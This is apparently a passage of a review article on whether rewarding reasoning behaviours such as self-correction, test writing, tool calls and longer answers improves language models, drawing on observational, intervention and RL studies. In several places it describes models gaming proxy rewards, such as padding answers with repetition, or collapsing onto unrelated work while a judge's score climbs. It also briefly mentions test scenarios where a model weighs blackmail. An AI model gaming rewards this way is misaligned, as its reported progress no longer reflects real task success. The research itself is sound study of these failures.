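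Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark faults in each run, such as factual errors and invalid inferences. Runs without a marked fault were correct 96% to 99% of the time, so self-correction could hardly have improved their success rate. Among the 4,778 runs with at least one marked fault, those with self-correction had a success rate 39 percentage points higher than those without it.

We would expect this if corrections repair mistakes, but there are other possible explanations. A minor slip may be easier to notice and also less likely to ruin the answer. The list of faults also includes "lucky guess", which by definition applies only to correct answers, so whether a run entered this comparison depended partly on whether it succeeded.

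Hedging may be another symptom of a failing attempt. Wang compared models' attempts at the same visual puzzles, adjusting for length and for differences between models. Failed attempts had 0.43 more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful ones. Feng and colleagues found that a larger share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted failure in all ten of their models, more consistently than review did. Abandoned lines give a model more to review, so they may explain part of the association between review and wrong answers.

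Reverse causation can also make a behaviour look more useful than it is, as when a command-line agent checks its program only because it has finished with turns left. *Oops, Wait* (2026) examined where "wait" falls relative to a jump in the probability of the correct answer. The word tends to introduce a change of approach before the jump and a second look at already correct work after it, so counting the word combines two different behaviours.

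Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the reflections they identified confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

A yes-or-no label for a behaviour also leaves out when it occurs. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that bursts of backtracking were more common in wrong AIME solutions, but began earlier in the correct solutions that had them. On the 2024 problems, the typical first burst came after about 2,000 words in correct solutions and 3,000 in wrong ones. Early backtracking may be more useful, or correct solutions may be shorter and have less room for a late burst.

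### When the judge knows the answer

The high lift of confidence calibration has a different problem. GPT-4o was given the correct answer along with each run, which may have biased its labels. It was told to mark calibration when the model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. By that definition, a model that reasons poorly, says it is unsure and gets the answer wrong is well calibrated.

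GPT-4o almost never applied the label that way. It marked calibration in 84.7% of the correct text runs but only 0.6% of the incorrect ones (about 20 of roughly 3,150), even though it marked expressed uncertainty in about 970 of the incorrect runs. Some of those 970 may have expressed doubt and then committed too firmly to a wrong answer, but the judge probably often labelled confidence as misplaced because the answer was wrong. In this problem, called label leakage, information about the outcome gets into the label for the behaviour, so the lift partly measures the association of success with itself.

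Nyandwi and colleagues argue that calibration reflects sound reasoning and not just a correct answer, because GPT-4o marked it in only 3.4% of lucky guesses by the text models. However, GPT-4o labelled calibration and lucky guesses in the same reading, so a poor overall assessment of a run could have influenced both labels. The ranking barely changed when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, but random errors weaken an association, so this test doesn't show whether leakage strengthened it.

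The study's best evidence comes from Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which predicted the calibration label among correct runs with an AUC of 0.77 for the thinking version and 0.89 for the instruct version. Since all of these runs were correct, the label must contain some information besides correctness. We still don't know how much of the 79.6 points would remain with a judge that hadn't seen the answers.

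Comparing runs on the same question doesn't remove leakage, because the judge can still tell which of the eight runs were right. Leakage could also have inflated the same-question figure for self-correction. For example, if a model replaces a correct step with a wrong one, a judge with access to the answer may not count the change as a correction.

Experiments show that outside information can easily sway AI judges. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still marked the work as failed because of a false hint it had received earlier.

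Hiding the answer from the judge helps, but only partly, because a capable judge can often work it out. Feng and colleagues hid it when they had a model map out each run's abandoned steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among known biases that judges may overlook faulty steps and consider only whether the final result is correct.

The behaviour can also bias how the outcome is labelled. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" influence judges' verdicts. If a study relies on such a judge to decide which answers are correct, reflection could predict success only because it makes the judge more likely to mark an answer correct. Fixed rules like those of Yao and colleagues avoid these biases, though theirs had a problem with unfinished runs.

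### Reflection that rises during training

Some researchers track a model's behaviour alongside its accuracy during training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new kind of process reward and counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens. The count rose steadily, and so did accuracy on MATH-500. With two other process rewards, the count barely grew and accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their reward "fosters more meaningful reasoning behaviors".

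As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the joint rise is weak evidence that the extra reflection helped. The comparison with the other two rewards doesn't establish whether it did, because those models had learned to fill their answers with repetition. The repetition would probably have kept down the number of reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens whether or not reflection is useful.

*SRPO* (2025) treats a rise in reflective phrases during training as proof that the model has learned to verify its own work. But it counts responses that contain at least one such phrase, and longer responses are more likely to contain one.

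Training can lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. Liu and colleagues point out that the original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the training objective by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which tends to make wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues also found reflective phrases in the base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists several other studies that found reflection or self-correction in base models.

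### Choosing behaviours to test

Nyandwi and colleagues recommend checking whether a behaviour is associated with correct answers before rewarding it. This is an easy way to shorten a list of candidates. For example, with the question held fixed, expressed uncertainty had almost no association with success in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B (95% confidence interval from −2 to +3 points), so there is little reason to reward that model for expressing more of it. Planning already appeared in 91% of the thinking models' runs on MATH-500, so rewarding it could make it only slightly more common.

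Observational studies can also suggest how much a behaviour could improve accuracy. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, the text after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More rechecking of the same kind would probably add little. Better rechecking might add more, but these models did too little of it for us to estimate its effect from observation.

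Pooled lifts alone are a poor basis for rejecting a behaviour. Self-correction ranks seventh out of nine in the table, but it was one of the better predictors in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B when responses to the same question were compared.

A high lift doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. A bonus for confidence calibration would need a judge, and GPT-4o's calibration label matched whether the answer was correct in about 90% of the text runs. A bonus from a judge that sees the answer would therefore largely duplicate the outcome reward.

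Self-correction looks more promising, but a model can only correct itself after making a mistake. If it were rewarded for self-correcting, it could learn to write a mistake and then fix it. The models in these studies had no such incentive, so we can't infer from their lifts whether this would happen.

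## Experiments that request, force or remove a behaviour without training

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by changing a behaviour themselves. They give a trained model the same tasks under two conditions, one of which requests, forces or blocks the behaviour. Because the model and tasks are the same, neither the model's ability nor the tasks' difficulty can explain a difference in success. The tendency of runs that are already going well to include more checks can't explain it either.

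A model may ignore an instruction, so the instruction doesn't fully control the behaviour. As in the wellness-programme trial, the solution is to compare all the runs that received the instruction with all the runs that didn't. Comparing only the runs that complied would bring back the selection problem, since how well a run is going may affect whether the model complies.

### Test files in software repair

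A test file is a small program that an agent writes to check whether its changes to some software work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how these files relate to success, first by observation and then by experiment. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, and a simple agent program that gives the model a command line and advice to test edge cases. The table shows how often each of six models wrote at least one new test file. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

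| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Success rate with a test file | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | 75% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 63% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 61% | 43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 63% | 40% |

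GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always wrote one. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether test files help. Comparing runs by the same model is better, but GPT-5.2, Kimi and MiniMax each have 12 or fewer runs either with a test file or without one. For the other three models, runs with a test file succeeded more often than runs without one, and the difference was largest for DeepSeek, at 23 percentage points.

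When agents wrote test files, they ran them more often in failed runs (6.45 times on average) than in successful ones (4.82 times). This is probably reverse causation, since a struggling agent has more reason to keep testing.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts, and deleted the advice about edge cases from those two models' instructions. Each model attempted all 500 tasks again.

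| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in success rate, in points (95% confidence interval) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to +1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to +1.2) | −49.0% |
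| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to +2.2) | −32.9% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. DeepSeek's result is the most informative because its association between test files and success was so large. The instruction removed test files from about 74% of its runs. If the files had caused the whole 23-point difference, its success rate should have fallen by about 17 points. It fell by 1.8 points, and the confidence interval extends only to a fall of 5.8 points.

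Bad luck in the original runs probably explains part of the association. On 54 tasks, DeepSeek wrote no test file under either set of instructions, yet it solved 22 of them the first time and 30 the second. Some of the original runs may have gone wrong before the agent started testing, leaving it with neither a test file nor a solution.

The reverse happened on the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files as told. It solved 28 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 49 that it had previously solved. Dropping the files may not have caused this net loss of 21, because on all of these tasks the original run had got far enough to write a test. Some of those runs were probably lucky, and a second attempt would tend to do worse whatever the instruction. Across all 500 tasks, the net loss was only 9.

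The four models changed their test writing as requested in 1,363 cases, and the outcome stayed the same in 84.2% of them. This percentage is hard to interpret because outcomes also vary when an agent repeats a task under identical instructions, and the researchers ran each condition only once per task. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks each time, but 27 tasks went from solved to failed and 27 from failed to solved. If test files had a large effect in either direction, the gains and losses wouldn't balance so well.

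Smaller effects remain possible. Chen and colleagues warn that the results for Kimi and DeepSeek "do not establish equivalent effectiveness", since the intervals include losses large enough to matter. Both models did slightly worse without test files. If the instruction made no difference, a combined shift as large as theirs (22 tasks in 1,000) would happen about one time in seven. Gemini's result is also weak evidence, because its testing changed on so few tasks that a 3-point benefit from test files would have raised its overall success rate by only about 1 point.

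Agents in the experiment that wrote no test files could still check their work by running the project's existing tests or trying out short pieces of code at the command line. The results therefore concern only the value of adding new test files to those checks, and checking in general could still be very useful.

The files were often loose tests. For the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, the files contained roughly three to nine times as many statements that print a value as statements that compare a value with the expected one. A printed value reveals a mistake only if the agent reads it and notices that it is wrong.

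The instructions had a much clearer effect on the amount of computation. Kimi's average input fell from about 668,000 to 341,000 tokens per task, with 35% fewer calls to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files and produced 20% more output, but solved no more tasks.

The comparison has weaknesses besides the single run per task. The original runs came from a public leaderboard, and for some models they used a different version of the agent software, so the instruction may not be the only thing that changed. Restarting from a saved state would isolate the effect of one test file better than repeating the whole task, and it can also supply a training signal. The models date from late 2025, and more capable ones may write tests that catch more bugs.

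### Forcing a model to reconsider

Researchers can force a model to reflect by writing the first words of the reflection themselves. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *EDGE-GRPO* with models of about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took the models' wrong answers to mathematics questions, appended one of four prompts, such as "Wait!" or "Let's check it again!", and had the models continue. Averaged over the four prompts, most models reached the right answer less than 5% of the time, and none did so more than 10%.

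If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, fixing 5% of its mistakes would add 2 percentage points to its accuracy. The gain could be smaller in ordinary use, because the model wouldn't know which answers were wrong. It would have to reconsider all of them, and would sometimes abandon a correct one. But many of the questions a model gets wrong are too hard for it. Reflection can't fix those, so a low correction rate partly measures how hard the remaining questions are.

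In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight larger models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a more open-ended task. Each model had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. Three AI judges rejected questions that broke the rules, for example by copying an existing one. The model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote itself advice, and tried again.

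The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but reflection may have contributed little. The researchers kept every question that passed the first time, so a second attempt could only raise the rate. If each retry had the same 23% chance of passing as a first attempt, the overall rate would reach about 41%. A plain retry without advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and the third, a written explanation of the error, did somewhat better.

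When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time (484 of 567 cases). Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Still, a model that understood its mistake should repeat it less often than chance. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that the test didn't already contain it. On the second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

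### Removing checks from a chain of reasoning

Checking looks more useful in experiments that stop a model from making its usual checks. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a small classifier to detect when a model was about to recheck an intermediate result, then inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. The method was tested on five mathematics benchmarks with three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

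When the software intervened at every recheck it detected, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, and the reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter. Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

These losses occurred even though GPT-5 classified 85% to 95% of rechecks as merely confirming the earlier result. The few that caught a mistake apparently made up for the many redundant ones. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers observational support for this. In the reasoning it analysed, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% where a model explicitly corrected a step after checking it.

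The size of the loss is only a rough measure of what rechecks contribute. The inserted sentence presents a possibly wrong result as correct, which could itself add to the loss. But the models sometimes rechecked despite the sentence, which would make the loss understate the benefit of rechecking.

Long and colleagues then tried to block only the unnecessary rechecks. Whenever a model started a recheck, the software looked up the 30 most similar ones from earlier runs and intervened only if more than 80% of them had found nothing. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, while the reasoning was 8% to 9% shorter. Rechecks evidently differ in value, and the context gives some clue to which ones matter. A bonus that is the same for every recheck doesn't use that information.

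Kang and colleagues removed reflection by ending the reasoning once the model had produced a few plausible answers. This saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. In Qwen3-8B, cutting everything after the first answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the top of the range they had observed when comparing the first and last answers within each run. Differences in problem difficulty can't distort that comparison, because both answers come from the same attempt at the same problem.

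Removing text from a model's reasoning sometimes improves accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that runs with a larger share of abandoned steps were more likely to fail. When they then edited abandoned lines of reasoning out of models' runs, accuracy improved significantly. This suggests that part of the association is causal, and that a failed idea can mislead the model even after the model has given up on it.

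Limits on length can also make reflection look harmful. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that prevents a model from producing certain words associated with reflection. The evaluation counts a run as wrong if it reaches 32,768 tokens before the model finishes reasoning, so the ban could raise accuracy just by letting more runs finish. Unfinished runs can similarly distort the association between checking and success in command-line agents.

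### Measuring the influence of single sentences

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) intervened on one sentence at a time in 20 solutions by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions covered ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

For each sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place. They also had it continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it wrote something new there, and kept the continuations whose new sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of a sentence $S$ is the difference between the two sets of final answers $A$:

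$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ kept})\,\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Sentences containing a plan, or doubt followed by a change of approach, influenced the answer most, while those containing checks of earlier work influenced it less.

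One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was likely to give the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. In many later sentences, it rechecked and confirmed the arithmetic.

This doesn't show that checking is useless. A check that confirms a correct result leaves the answer unchanged, so if one check in twenty catches a mistake, the other nineteen will look unimportant. Checks also tend to come in the second half of a solution, when the answer may be largely settled. Some of the credit for a useful check may go to the doubt that led to it. In another solution, the model remarked that a difference seemed large, and this remark made several later checks more likely.

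Importance also has no sign, so a sentence that turns right answers into wrong ones can score as highly as one that does the opposite. This makes importance unsuitable as a reward without a separate measure of whether the answers improved.

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning can understate its influence, because the model may express the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. The paper also compared inserting sentences written by researchers with having the model generate many continuations and choosing one with the desired meaning. In scenarios where a model had to decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, the researchers' sentences had little effect on the decision, while the model's own sentences often had a large one.

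If the same holds for mathematics, the forced-reflection experiment probably underestimates the effect of spontaneous reflection. The researchers inserted "Wait!" where the model was about to stop, and the model may have continued without seriously rechecking its work.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested whether models actually use the steps they write. They altered the numbers in a step by up to 3, asked for the final answer immediately, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

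$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The first term is large if the answer depends on the step even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. The second is large if the step can lead the model to its original answer when the earlier reasoning is faulty, as a good check should.

Many steps scored close to zero. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, changed the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less. The figure was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks.

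Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where the earlier steps contained errors and the check was correct, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. They adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the check, in a direction associated with steps that do influence the answer. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases.

The scores probably overstate how many steps are useless, because making the model answer immediately misses any influence a step has through later steps. Bogdan and colleagues found that interrupting the model this way would have missed the importance of the decisive sentence in the base-16 problem. That sentence proposes converting the number to decimal, which helps only after the model has done the conversion.

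### Checks a model has not yet learned to make

All of these experiments test the checks that a model can already make. When GPT-5.2 wrote test files as instructed, it could not learn from one task to the next which tests expose mistakes. Reinforcement learning could let it learn this.

The forced-reflection results suggest that this kind of skill depends on training. In the *EDGE-GRPO* experiment, the models that corrected the most answers were those that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Fine-tuning another model on reflective examples also made its reflective responses more accurate. So if an instruction makes a model check more often but not succeed more often, that is good evidence against rewarding more checks of the same quality, but much weaker evidence against training the model to check better.

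## Training experiments that reward the occurrence of a behaviour

Besides Yao's bonus for checking, researchers have tested bonuses for writing code, finding relevant documents and giving longer answers. Some of these bonuses raised the success rate, some made no clear difference, and some ruined models that had been improving. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### A reward for the word "python"

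Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got one of the clearest gains with a very crude reward. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 problems. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote a predicted output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without.

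The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to every answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct, and 0 to every other answer. After 20 training steps, more than 99% of the answers used code. Accuracy rose by at least as much as it did in an experiment without training, where forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

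The reward did little for models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. The table shows how five models used code before training and how much the forced opening changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
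| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

In the four models that sometimes wrote code, the association correctly predicted whether the forced opening would help or hurt, but it predicted the size of the change poorly. Qwen2.5-7B left code out of only 8% of its answers, so adding code to those should have lowered its score by less than 2 points if the association fully explained the effect. The forced opening probably also changed how the model used code in the other 92%.

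Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have earned the reward by mentioning Python and then solving the problem in words. The rise in accuracy suggests that it mostly wrote real programs, presumably because before training it had rarely mentioned Python without also writing a program.

When the model was rewarded for correct answers, its use of code rose sharply and then fell to 47% of answers after 150 steps, by which time accuracy had reached 78.2%. On the problems where it switched from code to words, accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. A permanent bonus for code would have worked against this improvement.

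### Gains from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves with rewards that carry no useful information, so a gain in this model is weak evidence that a particular bonus works. Rewarding right answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate over these results, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

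Rewards assigned by coin flip should produce no steady change, since the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Typically, an update stops pushing a token once its probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the limit only cuts off its decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. This model already had a habit of writing code, and the share of its answers that contained code rose to more than 95%. When the researchers removed the limit, the steady gain disappeared and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

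*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead suggests that Qwen2.5 models had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao's results fit this explanation fairly well. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 problems, which are too recent for the models to have seen, the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

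*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that the known overlap involves test sets such as MATH-500, not the problems it used for training. That argument doesn't cover gains measured on MATH-500 itself. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu separately object that papers of this kind understate how well the models did before training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the model's starting accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text can raise it. Some of the gain from training may therefore just make up for a poor prompt.

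The dispute remains open. Some researchers have found gains in models outside the Qwen family and think the update limit is too weak to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and found that the result depended on the starting model and on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

The "python" reward probably had a real effect, since the forced opening helped this model without any training and hurt most of the others. But both tests used MATH-500, and the model stopped writing code when Shao and colleagues changed the story in familiar questions. The effect could be much smaller on unfamiliar problems.

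*Spurious Rewards* recommends training a comparison model on uninformative rewards to catch such false gains. Yao and colleagues compared a model trained on an outcome reward plus the bonus with one trained on the outcome reward alone. This also gives good protection, because both models get the general benefits of training.

### Rewarding an agent for finding the answer

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used that design to test a bonus for retrieval. The agents searched Wikipedia while answering questions. A correct answer in the required format received a reward of 1. A wrong answer in the right format received 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. This bonus is stricter than a reward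 for searching at all, because a search that doesn't find the answer adds nothing.

The researchers trained each model with GRPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares a run's reward with a learned prediction instead of with other runs. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | Method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
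| Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Larger bonuses for finding the answer lowered accuracy further in the 7-billion-parameter model, even though finding the answer clearly helps an agent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good searching, because a search that finds the answer often leads to a correct response.

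The design of the bonus may also have done some harm. Without the bonus, once the larger model has found the right passage, it earns 0.6 more for a right answer than for a wrong one. The bonus rewards the model for finding the passage, but only when its answer is wrong, so it cuts this difference to 0.5 and weakens the incentive to use the passage.

The reward for the required format worked better, at least for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It raised their accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. A search request in the wrong format never reaches the search engine, so here the correct format is a precondition for success. In models already trained to follow instructions, the same reward raised accuracy in three comparisons and lowered it in three. A format reward that was too large also lowered accuracy in the end.

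### Paying for tool calls only when the answer is right

A simpler bonus would reward the agent each time it calls a tool, whatever the tool returns. Jin and colleagues show why this could be a bad idea. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with search engines of different quality, without a search bonus. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With a weak keyword-based engine, it searched more often to make up for poor results, and with a strong one it made a moderate number of searches. A bonus for every search would have rewarded the agent for continuing to read random passages.

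A common refinement is to gate the bonus, giving it only if the final answer is right. *DeepEyes* (2025) trained a model to examine images as it reasons, and likewise designed its rewards to promote successful runs that use visual tools strategically.

Suppose a bonus of 0.1, gated on success, is added to the reward before GRPO normalises it. If all eight runs in a group fail, none gets the bonus, so the agent no longer learns to call tools on tasks it can't solve. If four runs succeed and two of those called the tool, those two get an advantage of +1.09, only slightly more than the +0.90 for the other two successes. But if all eight succeed and four called the tool, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The bonus therefore has its full effect on tasks the agent can solve with or without the tool.

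Gating therefore shifts the pressure to call the tool from hard tasks to easy ones, where a needless call wastes time but rarely causes failure. It doesn't identify the runs in which the tool helped.

### Rewards for longer answers

Length is an appealing proxy for effort, and models can easily increase it. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from a larger model's solutions to reason at length. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

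They then rewarded shorter right answers more than longer ones. Wrong answers earned more if they were longer, to encourage the model to spend longer on problems it couldn't yet solve. Training became more stable and test scores improved.

With further training, however, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases made the answers shorter and more accurate. Like Yao's penalty, it targeted the repetition itself rather than the whole run, which worked best. Another variant gave a higher reward for longer correct answers, and length grew explosively.

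Yeo and colleagues also found that a model can improve much without reflecting more. Outcome rewards alone raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the model did not use words such as "wait" and "recheck" more often. Since random rewards also help this model, the result may not generalise to others. In their Llama experiments, changing how far back through a response the reward for a right answer extended made the model switch approaches more often, but it abandoned good ones too early and its scores fell.

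Penalising length can also shorten answers without reducing accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an adaptive penalty shortened the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6,613 to 4,367 tokens, while accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.5%. A fixed penalty on every step cut the length to 2,930 tokens, but accuracy fell to 42.7%. Much of the original length evidently did not improve accuracy, but some of it did.

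### Better reasoning scores and more checking

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, rewarded the quality of the reasoning and got more checking as a side effect. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, compared each correct solution with a reference solution and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. The method gates this score by normalising it only among the correct runs in a group, then adds it to the outcome advantage:

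$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \frac{q_i - \operatorname{mean}_C(q)}{\operatorname{std}_C(q)}$$

$q_i$ is the quality score and $C$ is the set of correct runs. Wrong runs get only the outcome term, as do all runs in groups with fewer than two correct runs. A correct run with poor reasoning can therefore receive a negative total advantage.

The method improved average accuracy in all five models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% when trained with outcome rewards alone. Tan and colleagues also replaced the quality score with random numbers or with the answer's length to test whether any extra signal would have worked as well. The table shows OlympiadBench accuracy in a matched set of training runs.

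| Signal added to the outcome reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Quality score, right answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score, right answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Comparing the two length signals tests gating directly. The model collapsed when length was rewarded without gating. Gating prevented the collapse, but accuracy rose only briefly and then fell below the level reached with the outcome reward alone, so length was still not a good behaviour to reward.

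Replacing the outcome reward with the quality score was also harmful. Accuracy first rose to 44%, then dropped to 2.4% while the score climbed to its maximum. In all three answers that the researchers sampled for a hard divisibility problem, the model began sensibly, then turned to the same unrelated vector exercise and solved that instead.

On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, the model trained with gated quality scores explicitly checked its answer 47.7% of the time, for example by substituting a solution back into the equation. The model trained on outcomes alone did so 22.7% of the time. The grading instructions don't mention checking, but the judge gave slightly higher scores to answers that included it. In a sample of correct answers from the untrained model, those with a checking phrase averaged 0.88, compared with 0.84 for those without.

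The extra checking probably explains little of the 5-point gain. Both models had solved all the problems in this comparison, so it can't show a check correcting a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues found that, in most models, at most about 2% of checks fixed a mistake. At that rate, adding checks to another 25% of answers would raise accuracy by only half a point. The checks may be more effective than that, or more common on problems where the model starts out wrong, but no experiment has measured their contribution separately.

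A more likely explanation is more careful reasoning throughout. On a problem about pairs of positive integers, the model trained on outcomes alone rejected a valid solution by claiming that 1 wasn't a positive integer "in the context of the circle's radius". The other model listed all twelve candidates and tested each one. Researchers could measure what the final checks add by blocking them in the trained model and seeing how far accuracy falls.

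### What separates the gains from the failures

| Result | Rewarded behaviour | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Using the word "python" | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
| Gain | Using the required search format | Most Qwen2.5 base models, 3 to 14 billion |
| Gain | Avoiding repetition | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B |
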